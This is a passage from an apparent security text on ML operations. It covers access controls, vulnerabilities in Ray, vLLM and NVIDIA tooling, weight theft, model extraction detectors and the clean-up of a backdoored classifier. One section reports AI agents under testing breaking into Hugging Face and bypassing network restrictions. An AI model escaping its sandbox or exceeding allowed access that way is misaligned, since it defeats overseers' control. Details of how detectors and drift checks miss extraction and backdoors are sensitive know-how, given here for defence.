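Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how complete bills of materials were for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. Few publishers provide a bill of materials, so the study used an OWASP tool to generate one from each model's page. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and none scored above 68.7.

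| Information | Share of generated lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

These figures depend on both the publishers' pages and the tool. Eleven fields, including intended use and test metrics, were empty in all 97,940 lists. Many Hugging Face pages contain this information, so the tool probably failed to extract it. The scores can also be too high, because the tool counts a field as complete if it contains anything. Almost every list had a description, for example, but nearly all the descriptions were placeholder text.

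Even a completed dataset field may not be enough when investigating an incident, because a dataset's name does not show which version the developer used, and an attacker may have poisoned only one version. The sorting company can avoid this by generating its list from the provenance record, which already contains the hashes of the data snapshot, base model and container image. It should add the packages inside the image and keep the list for as long as it keeps the model or anything fine-tuned from it.

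## Access to data, computing clusters and model weights

Hashes and signatures can show that somebody has changed a file, but not that somebody has copied it. They also don't stop an intruder who can log in as the service that signs the models. The sorting company therefore has to decide who can access its data, machines and weights.

### An access table for the Monday run

The table below covers two people and three programs. "None" means the system refuses the request, not just that a company policy forbids it.

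| | Raw data | Training code | Registry | Production weights | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Read, add snapshots | Propose changes to data scripts | None | None | Read the data job's logs |
| Data scientist (researcher) | Read a sample without names | Propose changes | Read | None | Read the training job's logs |
| Training job | Read this week's prepared snapshot only | Read one reviewed commit | Read the base model, add one candidate | None | Add entries |
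| Release job | None | None | Read tested candidates | Add a version | Add entries |
| Serving process | None | None | None | Read approved versions | Add entries |

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The serving process, for example, handles text from strangers. Under this rule, an intruder who took it over could copy the current weights and send messages to the wrong department, but could not read the training data or tamper with the next version of the model.

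Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. The data scientist needs a colleague's approval to change the training code, and the training job can produce a model but not put it into production. This protects the company from dishonest employees and stolen passwords. It fails if one person holds two of the roles, which is hard to avoid in a small team. It also fails if an intruder can collect several people's tokens, as in the second attack on LiteLLM.

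The data scientist can't open the full dataset, but she has indirect access to it because she writes the code that the training job runs on it. If she added a line that printed every message, she could read them all in the training log. Reviewers should look for such lines, and the job should log only numbers, such as its error rate. Whoever administers the permissions can grant themselves any access in the table, so changing them should require a second person's approval. The logs should be kept in an account with a different administrator.

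### Why research needs more access

The release job does the same thing every week, so an engineer can list its permissions in advance. The access that research needs is harder to predict. If the model starts confusing cancellations with billing questions, the data scientist has to read the messages it misclassified before she can tell whether she also needs last year's messages or the customers' order histories. If every request takes two days, she will be tempted to ask for everything at once or to keep a copy of the data on her laptop.

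She does much of this work in a notebook, which stores the results next to the code. A saved notebook can therefore contain customer messages, and sometimes a password she pasted in to reach a database. The machine that runs the notebook may stay on for weeks and keep access that she needed for only one afternoon.

Graphics processors are expensive, so researchers usually share them in a cluster, a group of machines that divide up the work. If everyone's jobs run under one service account and write to one disk, a researcher can accidentally overwrite a colleague's model, and a malicious package in one experiment can read the files of another training job.

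The company can give research its own cloud account, which holds a copy of the data without names and has no permission to write to the registry. When the data scientist needs the full messages, she can request access that starts within minutes, expires after a day and is logged. Notebook machines should shut down when idle and fetch short-lived credentials instead of storing passwords. Even the copy without names needs protection, because a customer who describes an unusual order in detail may still be recognisable.

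### Microsoft's storage link

Researchers also share files with outsiders. In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models through a link on GitHub. The link was a shared access signature, a web address that contains its own signed permission. Whoever creates one chooses which files it opens, what people can do with them and when it expires. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, this link opened the entire storage account and let anyone change or delete files. After a renewal in 2021, it was valid until 2051.

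The account contained another 38 terabytes of private files. They included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal Teams messages. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later, almost three years after it first appeared.

The link opened 38 terabytes of private data in total. Fortune (2023) described all of it as personal data, but the personal data that Wiz describes was in the backups. Fortune also quotes Microsoft's statement that the leak did not expose customer data or put other internal services at risk. Wiz did not report any misuse of the link, but misuse could have gone unnoticed because Azure keeps detailed logs of such access only if somebody has turned them on for that account.

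Write access was arguably more dangerous than read access. The models were in a pickle-based format, so an attacker could have replaced them with files that ran code on the computer of anyone who followed Microsoft's instructions.

Administrators have trouble finding links of this kind. The creator's browser signs the link with the account's key, so Azure has no record of it, and the account still appears private. An administrator can cancel a link only by replacing the key, which also cancels every other link signed with it. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. It also suggests a type of link that is tied to a user's identity and expires within seven days.

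### Ray clusters without a password

Ray is an open-source program that spreads Python work over many machines, and companies use it to train and run models. For years, anyone who could reach a Ray cluster's dashboard over the network could run jobs on the cluster without a password. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, regards running submitted code as Ray's purpose and expects users to keep their clusters on a closed network. When researchers reported the missing password check as a vulnerability in 2023, Anyscale disputed the report. Many scanners ignore disputed vulnerabilities, so companies that relied on those scanners got no warning.

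Attackers were already breaking into these clusters. *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attacks, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among its targets. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, found hundreds of compromised clusters, many of them used to mine cryptocurrency. The machines also held database passwords, cloud credentials and Hugging Face tokens that could have let an attacker replace a company's published models.

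*Towards Secure MLOps* states that more than $1 billion worth of data was stolen, which Oligo's report does not support. Oligo's figure of "almost a billion USD" is an estimate of the value of the machines and computing power that attackers might have taken over, and Oligo did not put a price on the stolen data. Renting one machine could cost up to $858,480 a year, so a year's rent for fewer than 1,200 of the most expensive machines would account for the whole sum.

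A different group exploited the same weakness in 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers publicly reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. They confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, and some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

The intruders again mined cryptocurrency, and they also stole database passwords. One server they reached had access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. To avoid attention, they used only about 60% of a machine's processing power and hid their work on the graphics processors, so Ray's dashboard showed 0% use of them. A company should compare the dashboard with figures from its cloud provider, which an intruder in the cluster is less likely to control.

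*Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced an optional access token. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the token on by default for clusters on a user's own machine, though one way of starting a cluster still only shows a warning if no token exists. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters. The token keeps outsiders out, but everyone on a cluster shares it and it never expires. It therefore can't give the data scientist less access than the training job, so the sorting company would still need separate clusters for research and production.

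Attackers can also reach Ray on a developer's laptop. On 17 August 2026, CISA added another Ray flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal agencies three days to fix it. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a malicious web page could run commands on the laptop of a developer who opened it in Firefox or Safari while running an old version of Ray. A firewall around the company's cluster would not have blocked the attack, because the request came from the developer's browser. Ray had fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, almost nine months before the listing. The listing is evidence that attacks took place, but not of how many.

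### Stolen credentials on managed platforms

On a managed platform, a cloud provider runs the training service and requires a login, so attackers look for credentials. IBM X-Force tested what an attacker could do with stolen credentials. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, covers Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. *Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, adds Amazon SageMaker and MLflow, an open-source program for tracking experiments and storing models. Hawkins and his colleagues carried out the attacks in the second report during authorised tests for clients. The results show that these attacks are possible, but don't show how often criminals use them.

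In one scenario, the tester takes over a data scientist's workstation and uses her Azure login to open a notebook. The tester finds a password for an MLflow server in the notebook and uses it to download the company's models. After the break-in, the tester uses only valid accounts and does only what those accounts are allowed to do, so the theft is hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

On SageMaker, the tester could copy a model with read-only access to the platform and its underlying storage. To replace the model, he also needed write access to the storage, but not to SageMaker. So even if the sorting company sets up its registry as in the access table, anyone who can write to the underlying storage could still replace its models. The company has to apply the same limits to the storage as to the registry. It should also narrow the data scientist's access to the registry, because a thief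 with her password could copy every model she can read, and she may need only the candidates she is working on.

Someone with access to the code can reach the same machines. In another scenario, the tester finds a token for the code repository on a shared drive and uses it to edit a project file. The training system automatically fetches and runs the new version, which gives him control of the training machine and access to any passwords in its environment variables. Under the access table, the training job can read only a reviewed commit, which blocks this route provided the stolen token can't also be used to approve the change.

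Two of the scenarios begin with device-code phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into approving a login on the attacker's device. The company can disable device-code login if nobody needs it. It can also accept requests to the platform only from its own network, so a stolen token would not work on an outsider's computer. Neither measure stops an intruder working from the data scientist's machine.

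### Escape from a GPU container

A container gives a program its own view of the files on a machine, so several jobs can run side by side without access to one another's data. But all the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system, the kernel. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it is much more strongly separated. Containers that use NVIDIA's graphics processors usually depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to connect them to the hardware, and part of the toolkit runs outside the container with full rights over the machine.

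Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit accepted settings from the container's image, so an attacker who built the image could make the toolkit run their own code and take control of the whole machine, including every other container on it. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA published a fix in July 2025, about two months after Wiz reported the problem.

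Wiz estimated that the flaw might expose thousands of organisations. The flaw's entry in the CVE Program's public catalogue of software flaws includes an assessment by CISA that lists no exploitation. CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published the details, so it is weak evidence about whether attackers exploited the flaw later.

The risk is greatest in cloud services that run different customers' containers on the same machine, because one customer could have read or changed the others' data and models. The risk is smaller for a company with its own cluster, but if a researcher runs an untested image on the machine that trains the production model, the image could take over that training job. This can happen even if the machine has no connection to the public internet, because somebody only has to start the image.

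Wiz, which had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, concludes that companies should not rely on containers alone to keep jobs apart. The sorting company can run the Monday job in its own virtual machine and put research containers in a different one. This wastes some computing power, because neither can use a graphics processor that the other leaves idle, but the waste is small for a job that lasts a few hours a week.

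### Theft of weights

A thief would gain little by stealing the sorting company's base model, since he can download it for free. The fine-tuned weights are more sensitive because the model may have memorised some of the customer messages it was trained on. A fraudster with a copy of them could also test wordings in private until he found one that the model sent to the wrong department.

For a company that trains the most capable models, the weights are the main product. Weights that were very expensive to train can be copied for almost nothing. A thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen copy, and the developer cannot switch it off.

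RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
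| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. It also recommends protected hardware that produces attestations, so that the weights stay encrypted even while in use. It considers security level 5 unachievable without help from governments.

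Developers have since made some commitments, most of which fall well below level 5. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a limit on outgoing traffic. The standard does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, whom RAND includes at level 3. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends RAND's levels, up to level 4, for models with particular dangerous capabilities. These commitments can change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

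Level 2 would be a reasonable aim for the sorting company's weights, since the company does not need to defend itself against a state. Extra protection against insiders would be reasonable for its customer messages.

### Limiting outgoing traffic

Limiting a cluster's outgoing traffic makes it slower to steal a large model. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. A thief could send it out in 112 seconds at 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 31 hours at 10 megabits a second. Traffic between the machines in the cluster can stay fast, so the limit does not slow down training.

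The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in time. If nobody reads the alerts at the weekend, a theft that starts at 18:00 on Friday is complete by 01:00 on Sunday. The limit also protects smaller files much less, as the table shows. The table is based on an assumed 7 billion weights for the company's model and an assumed 520,000 messages a year, at two kilobytes each.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
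|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 1 minute 52 seconds | 31 hours |
| The same model compressed to four bits per weight | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 7.8 hours |
| The sorting company's model | 14 GB | 11 seconds | 3.1 hours |
| An adapter for a public base model | 100 MB | Less than a second | 80 seconds |
| A year of customer messages | 1 GB | Less than a second | 14 minutes |

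The company can set a tighter limit on the total volume of outgoing data because its model answers only with a department name. At 100 bytes per answer, 10,000 answers a week come to one megabyte. If the serving machine could send at most ten megabytes a week, copying out the 14 GB model would take almost 27 years. A company that runs a chatbot for millions of users can't set such a low limit, since its ordinary replies may add up to more data than the model.

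A limit on the training machine's connection does not stop someone from stealing a password, which is only a few bytes long, and it has no effect on traffic that takes another route. In the X-Force tests, the models came straight from the cloud platform, so such a limit would not have slowed the download. The company therefore has to restrict downloads from the storage service as well. An employee could still carry the weights out on a disk, and an outsider could copy the model's behaviour by querying it, which looks like normal use.

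Some attackers want computing power rather than data. The intruders on Ray clusters used it to mine cryptocurrency, which sends little data out. Blocking connections to unapproved addresses, which limits malicious packages, can also stop these attackers, but the company has to choose the approved addresses carefully. The 2025 group hosted its malware first on GitLab and then on GitHub, so a cluster allowed to reach either site could still have downloaded it. If another machine fetches the reviewed code beforehand, the training job doesn't need access to either site.

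### Workloads that are themselves a risk

Threats can come from inside a job, although access controls usually assume they come from outside. A training job runs third-party packages, and an AI agent being tested may look for ways around its restrictions. The agent is most likely to do this when developers are testing its hacking ability, because they give it tools and a goal and want to see how far it gets.

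In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking such a test broke into Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI then strengthened its controls and paused any internal work on its next model that did not meet them, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In September, another agent got past OpenAI's network restrictions during training, and the company paused more of its work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

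A developer running such a test should treat the agent as an intruder already inside the system. The test needs its own cloud account and virtual machines, with no internet connection and no credentials that work anywhere else. Agents that don't need to cooperate should not have shared storage through which they could exchange messages. A separate system that the agents can't reach should record what they do and be able to shut down the machines.

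The sorting company's model can't run commands, so it needs none of this. If the company later gave the model tools, such as one for issuing refunds, the model would need its own row in the access table. That row should include only permissions the company could accept even if a customer's message caused the model to misuse them. For example, the model could be allowed to propose refunds that a person has to approve.

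## Monitoring deployed models and responding to incidents

Access controls sometimes fail, and they do not stop a customer from sending harmful text to the ordinary inbox. The sorting company therefore needs records that help it notice an attack on the deployed model, work out how it happened and repair the damage.

### What to record along the serving path

Each message first passes through a gateway, which checks where it came from and limits how much one sender can submit. The gateway then sends the message to an inference server, a program such as vLLM or NVIDIA's Triton that keeps the model in memory and runs it on many messages at once. The model outputs a department name, and the mail system puts the message in that department's queue.

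| Point | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Time, channel, network address, message size, disguised customer number | Floods, groups of accounts acting together |
| Inference server | Software version, hash of the loaded model, response times, errors | Attacks on the server, an unapproved model |
| Model | Chosen department and its probability | Drift, sudden loss of confidence |
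| Department queue | Each correction and the agent who made it | Wrongly sorted messages, dishonest labels |
| Log storage | Who read or deleted entries | An intruder hiding his tracks |

The gateway gives each message a random ID that every later entry repeats, so an engineer can follow one message through all the logs. The record also includes the model's hash, so the engineer can list every message that a bad version sorted.

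Monitoring tools need protection too. DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool, publishes the load, temperature and errors of graphics processors. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing these data on the internet without a password. On hundreds of them, a stranger could crash the exporter by sending many requests at once, and the owner could then no longer see what the processors were doing. The sorting company should keep monitoring data inside its own network and raise an alarm if no data arrive for an hour.

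### Flaws in inference servers and gateways

A vLLM flaw made public in February 2026 let an attacker take over a server by sending it a link to a video. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses so that attackers cannot aim at a particular spot. According to *CVE-2026-22778*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, vLLM answered an invalid image with an error message containing one of these addresses. This reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then send a malformed video that made the image decoder write past the end of its memory, and use this to run commands on the server.

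The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that vLLM does not require a password by default. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* cites more than 3 million downloads of vLLM a month, but this overstates the flaw's reach, because it counts downloads rather than servers and the attack only works on models that accept video. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when it described the flaw. The sorting company's model accepts only text, so this attack would not have worked on it.

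In 2025, Wiz found a chain of three flaws in Triton that also began with a minor information leak and ended in control of the server. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*, an attacker could have used the chain to steal models or manipulate their answers, and Wiz reported it to NVIDIA in May. NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.07. Checking the signature on a model's weights would not reveal manipulated answers, because the server can change an answer after the model has produced it. Both attacks are a reason to send outsiders only a general error message and keep the details in an internal log.

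Some flaws spread because developers copy code from one another. Oligo Security found that vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and several other servers all loaded pickle data from network connections that required no login, so anyone who could reach such a connection could run code on the server. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) traces the pattern to a flaw in Meta's Llama software. Meta had fixed its own version a year earlier, but that did not fix the copies. In November 2025, SGLang's fix was still incomplete.

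Other faults appear only when a server handles several requests at once. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) describes a University of Maryland study that sent overlapping requests to vLLM and SGLang and found 16 vulnerabilities, 10 of which the developers confirmed. In some cases, one user's prompt appeared in another user's session. Users often assume that the model made such text up. If a stolen-card report is misrouted to deliveries, an engineer should therefore rerun the message alone before blaming the training data.

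In June 2026, CISA confirmed attacks on a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that let anyone with a valid key, even one with few rights, run commands on the gateway. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns* (2026) explains that an attacker who also exploited a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, didn't need a key. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that by September, CISA's list of newly exploited flaws included both LiteLLM and Starlette. LiteLLM fixed its flaw in version 1.83.7, but a company that may have been attacked also has to replace the keys that the gateway stored. The sorting company runs its own model, so its gateway needs no keys to outside AI services.

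### Measuring drift

Drift is a change in a model's inputs or outputs compared with a reference period. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An engineer divides the data into bins and calculates the share of messages in each bin during the reference period (the expected share, e) and now (the actual share, a). The index is the sum over all bins:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose that half of the company's messages used to arrive by email, 30% through the website and 20% through the app. This week, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

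| Channel | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Website | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| App | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.06. The products are never negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large one. In a week with 10,000 messages, random variation alone would give an index of about 0.0002 for three bins, which is far too little to explain the shift here.

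The index does not show why the shares changed. More messages would come through the app if the company had just redesigned it or if somebody had written a program to flood it, and the index would be the same in both cases if the shares were. To find the cause, an analyst has to look at other records, such as the age of the accounts, the similarity of their messages and whether the senders have ever bought anything.

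Like the release gate, the drift check needs a fixed baseline. If the app's share rises from 20% to 30% in ten equal weekly steps and email's share falls by the same amount, the index stays below 0.001 when the company compares each week with the one before.

A rare backdoor barely changes the index. Suppose the model normally sends 50% of messages to billing, 30% to deliveries, 18% to cancellations and 2% to fraud. If a trigger diverts five fraud reports to billing in a batch of 10,000 messages, the index is about 0.00001. Random variation alone would typically produce a value more than 20 times as large. Even if the model sent half of all fraud reports to billing, the index would be only about 0.007, because fraud is such a small share of the total. A simple count of the messages sent to the fraud team would make this larger failure obvious, since the team would get about 100 reports instead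 of the usual 200, but it would not reveal the loss of five.

### Model extraction

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains another model on the answers. AI companies also call this distillation, a technique that is legitimate when developers use it on their own models. Small text classifiers are among the easier targets. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes how researchers copied classifiers built on BERT, an older language model from Google, by fine-tuning another model on their answers. Even random queries were enough, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026).

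That paper also distinguishes copies that match the original only on ordinary inputs from copies that match it even on inputs designed to fool it. The first kind is enough for a competitor who wants a cheap message sorter, but a fraudster looking for wordings that the company's model misreads needs the second.

The largest reported campaigns target the makers of leading models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges, made between May and July, to Alibaba. These figures and attributions come from the company that was copied,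 but NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes similar accusations against six Chinese developers, including those four.

Rate limits, which cap the number of queries from each account, make copying slower and more expensive but do not prevent it. The traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If all the accounts were active, they averaged about 860 queries each, or one every 100 seconds, which is not an unusual rate for a program. When Anthropic banned an account, the operators replaced it. The US agencies add that the developers spread their queries over several providers, so no single provider could count them all.

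It is also unclear how low a query limit would have to be. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on its answers to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 queries. With the simplest method, the copies' average accuracy on six tests was 60.7%, 61.1% and 60.5%, respectively. The copies started from a capable 8-billion-parameter model, so most of this accuracy probably came from the starting model rather than the copied answers. The benchmark therefore does not establish a safe number of queries.

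### Analysing the queries

A provider can also look for suspicious patterns in the queries themselves. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into a list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Their detector then compares 1,500 incoming queries with samples of past harmless ones:

MMD² = S(new, new) + S(old, old) − 2S(new, old)

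MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and S is the average similarity between a query from one group and a query from the other, excluding comparisons of a query with itself. The result is close to zero if the new queries resemble the old ones as much as they resemble each other. A high result sets off an alarm.

The detector examined queries in windows of 1,500. It flagged 0.3% of harmless windows and every window that contained only attack queries. It flagged 93.7% of windows when attack queries made up a tenth of the traffic, but only 59% when they made up a twentieth. In a separate test with windows of 100 queries, it caught 1.2% of attacks when they made up a twentieth of the traffic. This weakness matters in practice because attackers do mix their queries with other traffic. Anthropic describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the copying with other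 customers' requests.

The detector also depends on clean reference data. When Liu, Guo and Dong added attack queries to the supposedly harmless reference data until they made up 5% of it, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 62.7%. Detection of traffic with the same 5% share of attack queries fell from 59.7% to 0.3%. An attacker who starts slowly enough could therefore poison the reference data before anyone notices the attack.

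Natural-looking queries are the hardest to detect. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, two of three detectors, including MMD, flagged all the traffic from an attack that generated its queries from templates and follow-up questions. When the attacker instead used questions drawn mostly from real conversations, the three detectors flagged between 0% and 5% of the traffic. The benchmark's false-alarm rates are unreliable because they rest on only four batches of harmless queries.

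Detectors that use only the text ignore much of the information a provider has. Anthropic linked accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, so the gateway should record such details. The sorting company's customers see only which department replies, so theft of its weights is a greater risk to the company than someone copying the model through its outputs.

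Proving afterwards that a rival's model is a copy is also difficult. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested a method that compares a suspect model's answers with the original's, but unrelated models usually scored higher than the copies. The method's AUROC was 0.167, where guessing would give 0.5. The test was small and perhaps unfair to the method, since three of the four "unrelated" models came from the same developer as the original.

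### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector flags 99% of hostile requests and 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is hostile. Out of a million requests, 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, about 1%, are correct.

Even if the detector caught all 100 hostile requests, still only about 1% of its alerts would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of them correct. Requiring a second detector to agree has a similar effect, but only if the two make different mistakes.

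At 10,000 messages a week, the sorting company would get about 101 alerts, only one of which would be a real attack. Spending five minutes on each would take an analyst more than eight hours, and after a few weeks of false alarms the analyst might stop reading carefully. The company can choose a quicker response, such as having a person sort every flagged message. That takes perhaps a minute per message and prevents the damage even if nobody realises which message was the attack.

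Judging a window of traffic instead of each request also reduces the number of alerts. A service with 3 million queries a day has 2,000 windows of 1,500 queries. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per window, it would get about six false alarms a day. The analyst still has to find out which accounts in the window caused the alarm.

### Logs as a risk

Logging everything makes incidents easier to investigate, but the logs are also worth stealing. Customers write their names, addresses and sometimes card numbers in their messages, and error reports can include passwords from environment variables. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign AI developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models. Rate limits do not affect these buyers because they send no queries of their own.

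The company can leave the message text out of its monitoring logs and store only the ID. An investigator who needs the text looks it up in the customer database, where the usual access rules apply. The company should hash customer numbers with a secret key, because with an ordinary hash anyone could hash every possible ten-digit number and see which one matches. The program should filter passwords and tokens out of error reports before writing the reports to disk.

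Deleting logs quickly limits the damage if they are stolen, but a company may need old logs to investigate poisoning it discovers months after it began. Log entries without text take up only about 104 MB a year at 200 bytes per message, so the company can keep them for as long as it keeps the models they refer to. It can delete detailed debugging logs after a few weeks.

Text kept out of the logs can still leak from the server's memory. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama that probably affected more than 300,000 servers. An attacker could upload a GGUF file that contained less data than its stated size. While converting the file, Ollama read past its end and copied adjacent memory, which could include keys and other users' conversations, into the new model. The attacker could then use Ollama to send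 that model to their own server. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. Companies can limit the harm from similar flaws by giving the inference server as few passwords as possible.

### Responding to a poisoned weekly model

On Wednesday 10 June 2026, the fraud team finds four stolen-card reports in the billing queue, all of which mention Kestrel-9. An engineer runs 100 known fraud reports through the model, and it sends three to billing. When she adds "Kestrel-9" to each report, it sends 92 to billing, so the model almost certainly has a backdoor.

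She stops the retraining schedule and, before anyone deletes anything, copies the model, logs and data snapshots to storage that nobody can alter. She then adds a rule to the gateway that sends every message containing "Kestrel-9" to a person. The rule takes minutes to add, but it blocks only the trigger she knows about.

To choose a version for the rollback, she runs the 100 altered reports through older models in the registry. The model from 30 March sorts them normally and the one from 6 April does not, so she restores the March version that afternoon. It was not trained on messages about products launched since then, so staff sort any message it classifies with low probability.

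She then searches the snapshots and finds that the Kestrel-9 messages first appear in the one from 16 March. The 30 March model had therefore already trained on some of the poison, though too little to show in her test. She replaces it with the model from 9 March. The provenance records show that 13 weekly models and two of the data scientist's experiments trained on poisoned snapshots. The company marks all of them as unsafe so that nobody can restore them.

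Those 13 models sorted about 120,000 messages. Reading them all would take too long, so the company runs the 9 March model on the messages that went to billing, and staff read those it would send to fraud. They also read every message with the trigger.

The company has to find out how the poisoned messages got in. If every one also appears in the mail server's records, an outsider probably sent them and never needed a password. If a message appears only in the snapshot, somebody with access to the database or the preparation script put it there. In that case, the engineer should immediately revoke every credential that allowed changes to either, check that the old ones no longer work, and look for other changes made with them. If an agent's account set suspicious labels, the company should also revoke that account's sessions, since a thief may have been using it.

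In this case, six customer accounts sent 30 messages, all through the ordinary inbox. The company removes everything those accounts sent, because the attacker may have planted a second trigger. It also corrects the labels on real fraud reports that the bad models sent to billing and nobody rerouted. Otherwise, the next model could relearn part of the fault from those labels, even without the attacker's messages.

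The company then retrains from the base model, because last week's weights still contain the backdoor. It adds tests to the release gate that put Kestrel-9 and similar phrases into known fraud reports. The weekly schedule resumes once a model passes these tests and the company has found a way to limit new accounts, since the attacker can open six more.

### Patching a model

Programmers fixed the vLLM flaw by changing the faulty code and publishing a new version. Reviewers could read the change, and users could install it without expecting the rest of the program to behave differently. Nobody can fix the sorting model this way because no line of code links Kestrel-9 to billing. The company has to change the data and retrain the model. The new model may sort some unrelated messages differently, so it needs the full set of tests, and passing them does not prove that the backdoor is gone.

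The sorting company can retrain its model in a few hours. A developer that finds poison in the data for a large base model might have to repeat months of training, so it would prefer to remove only the unwanted behaviour. The evidence that this works is mixed. Training on clean data weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but only slowly, and the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. Adversarial training on activations did better, at least in its developers' tests.

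Developers who know the trigger can train the model on examples that pair it with correct answers. These examples should supply the contradicting evidence that the original data lacked, but they do not address undiscovered triggers.

The voting method by Levine and Feizi allows exact removal, because each training message affects only one of the models. If the company had trained 240 models this way, the 30 poisoned messages could have affected at most 30 of them. Retraining those models on data without the poisoned messages would take at most an eighth of the original work and give the same models as if the messages had never arrived. But the company would have had to choose this method, with its high running costs, before the attack.

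None of this helps if the backdoor came with the downloaded base model, because the company does not have the data to retrain that model. The company then has to switch to another base model, repeat the intake checks and fine-tune again. Until then, it can roll back only if it kept an older version built on a different base.

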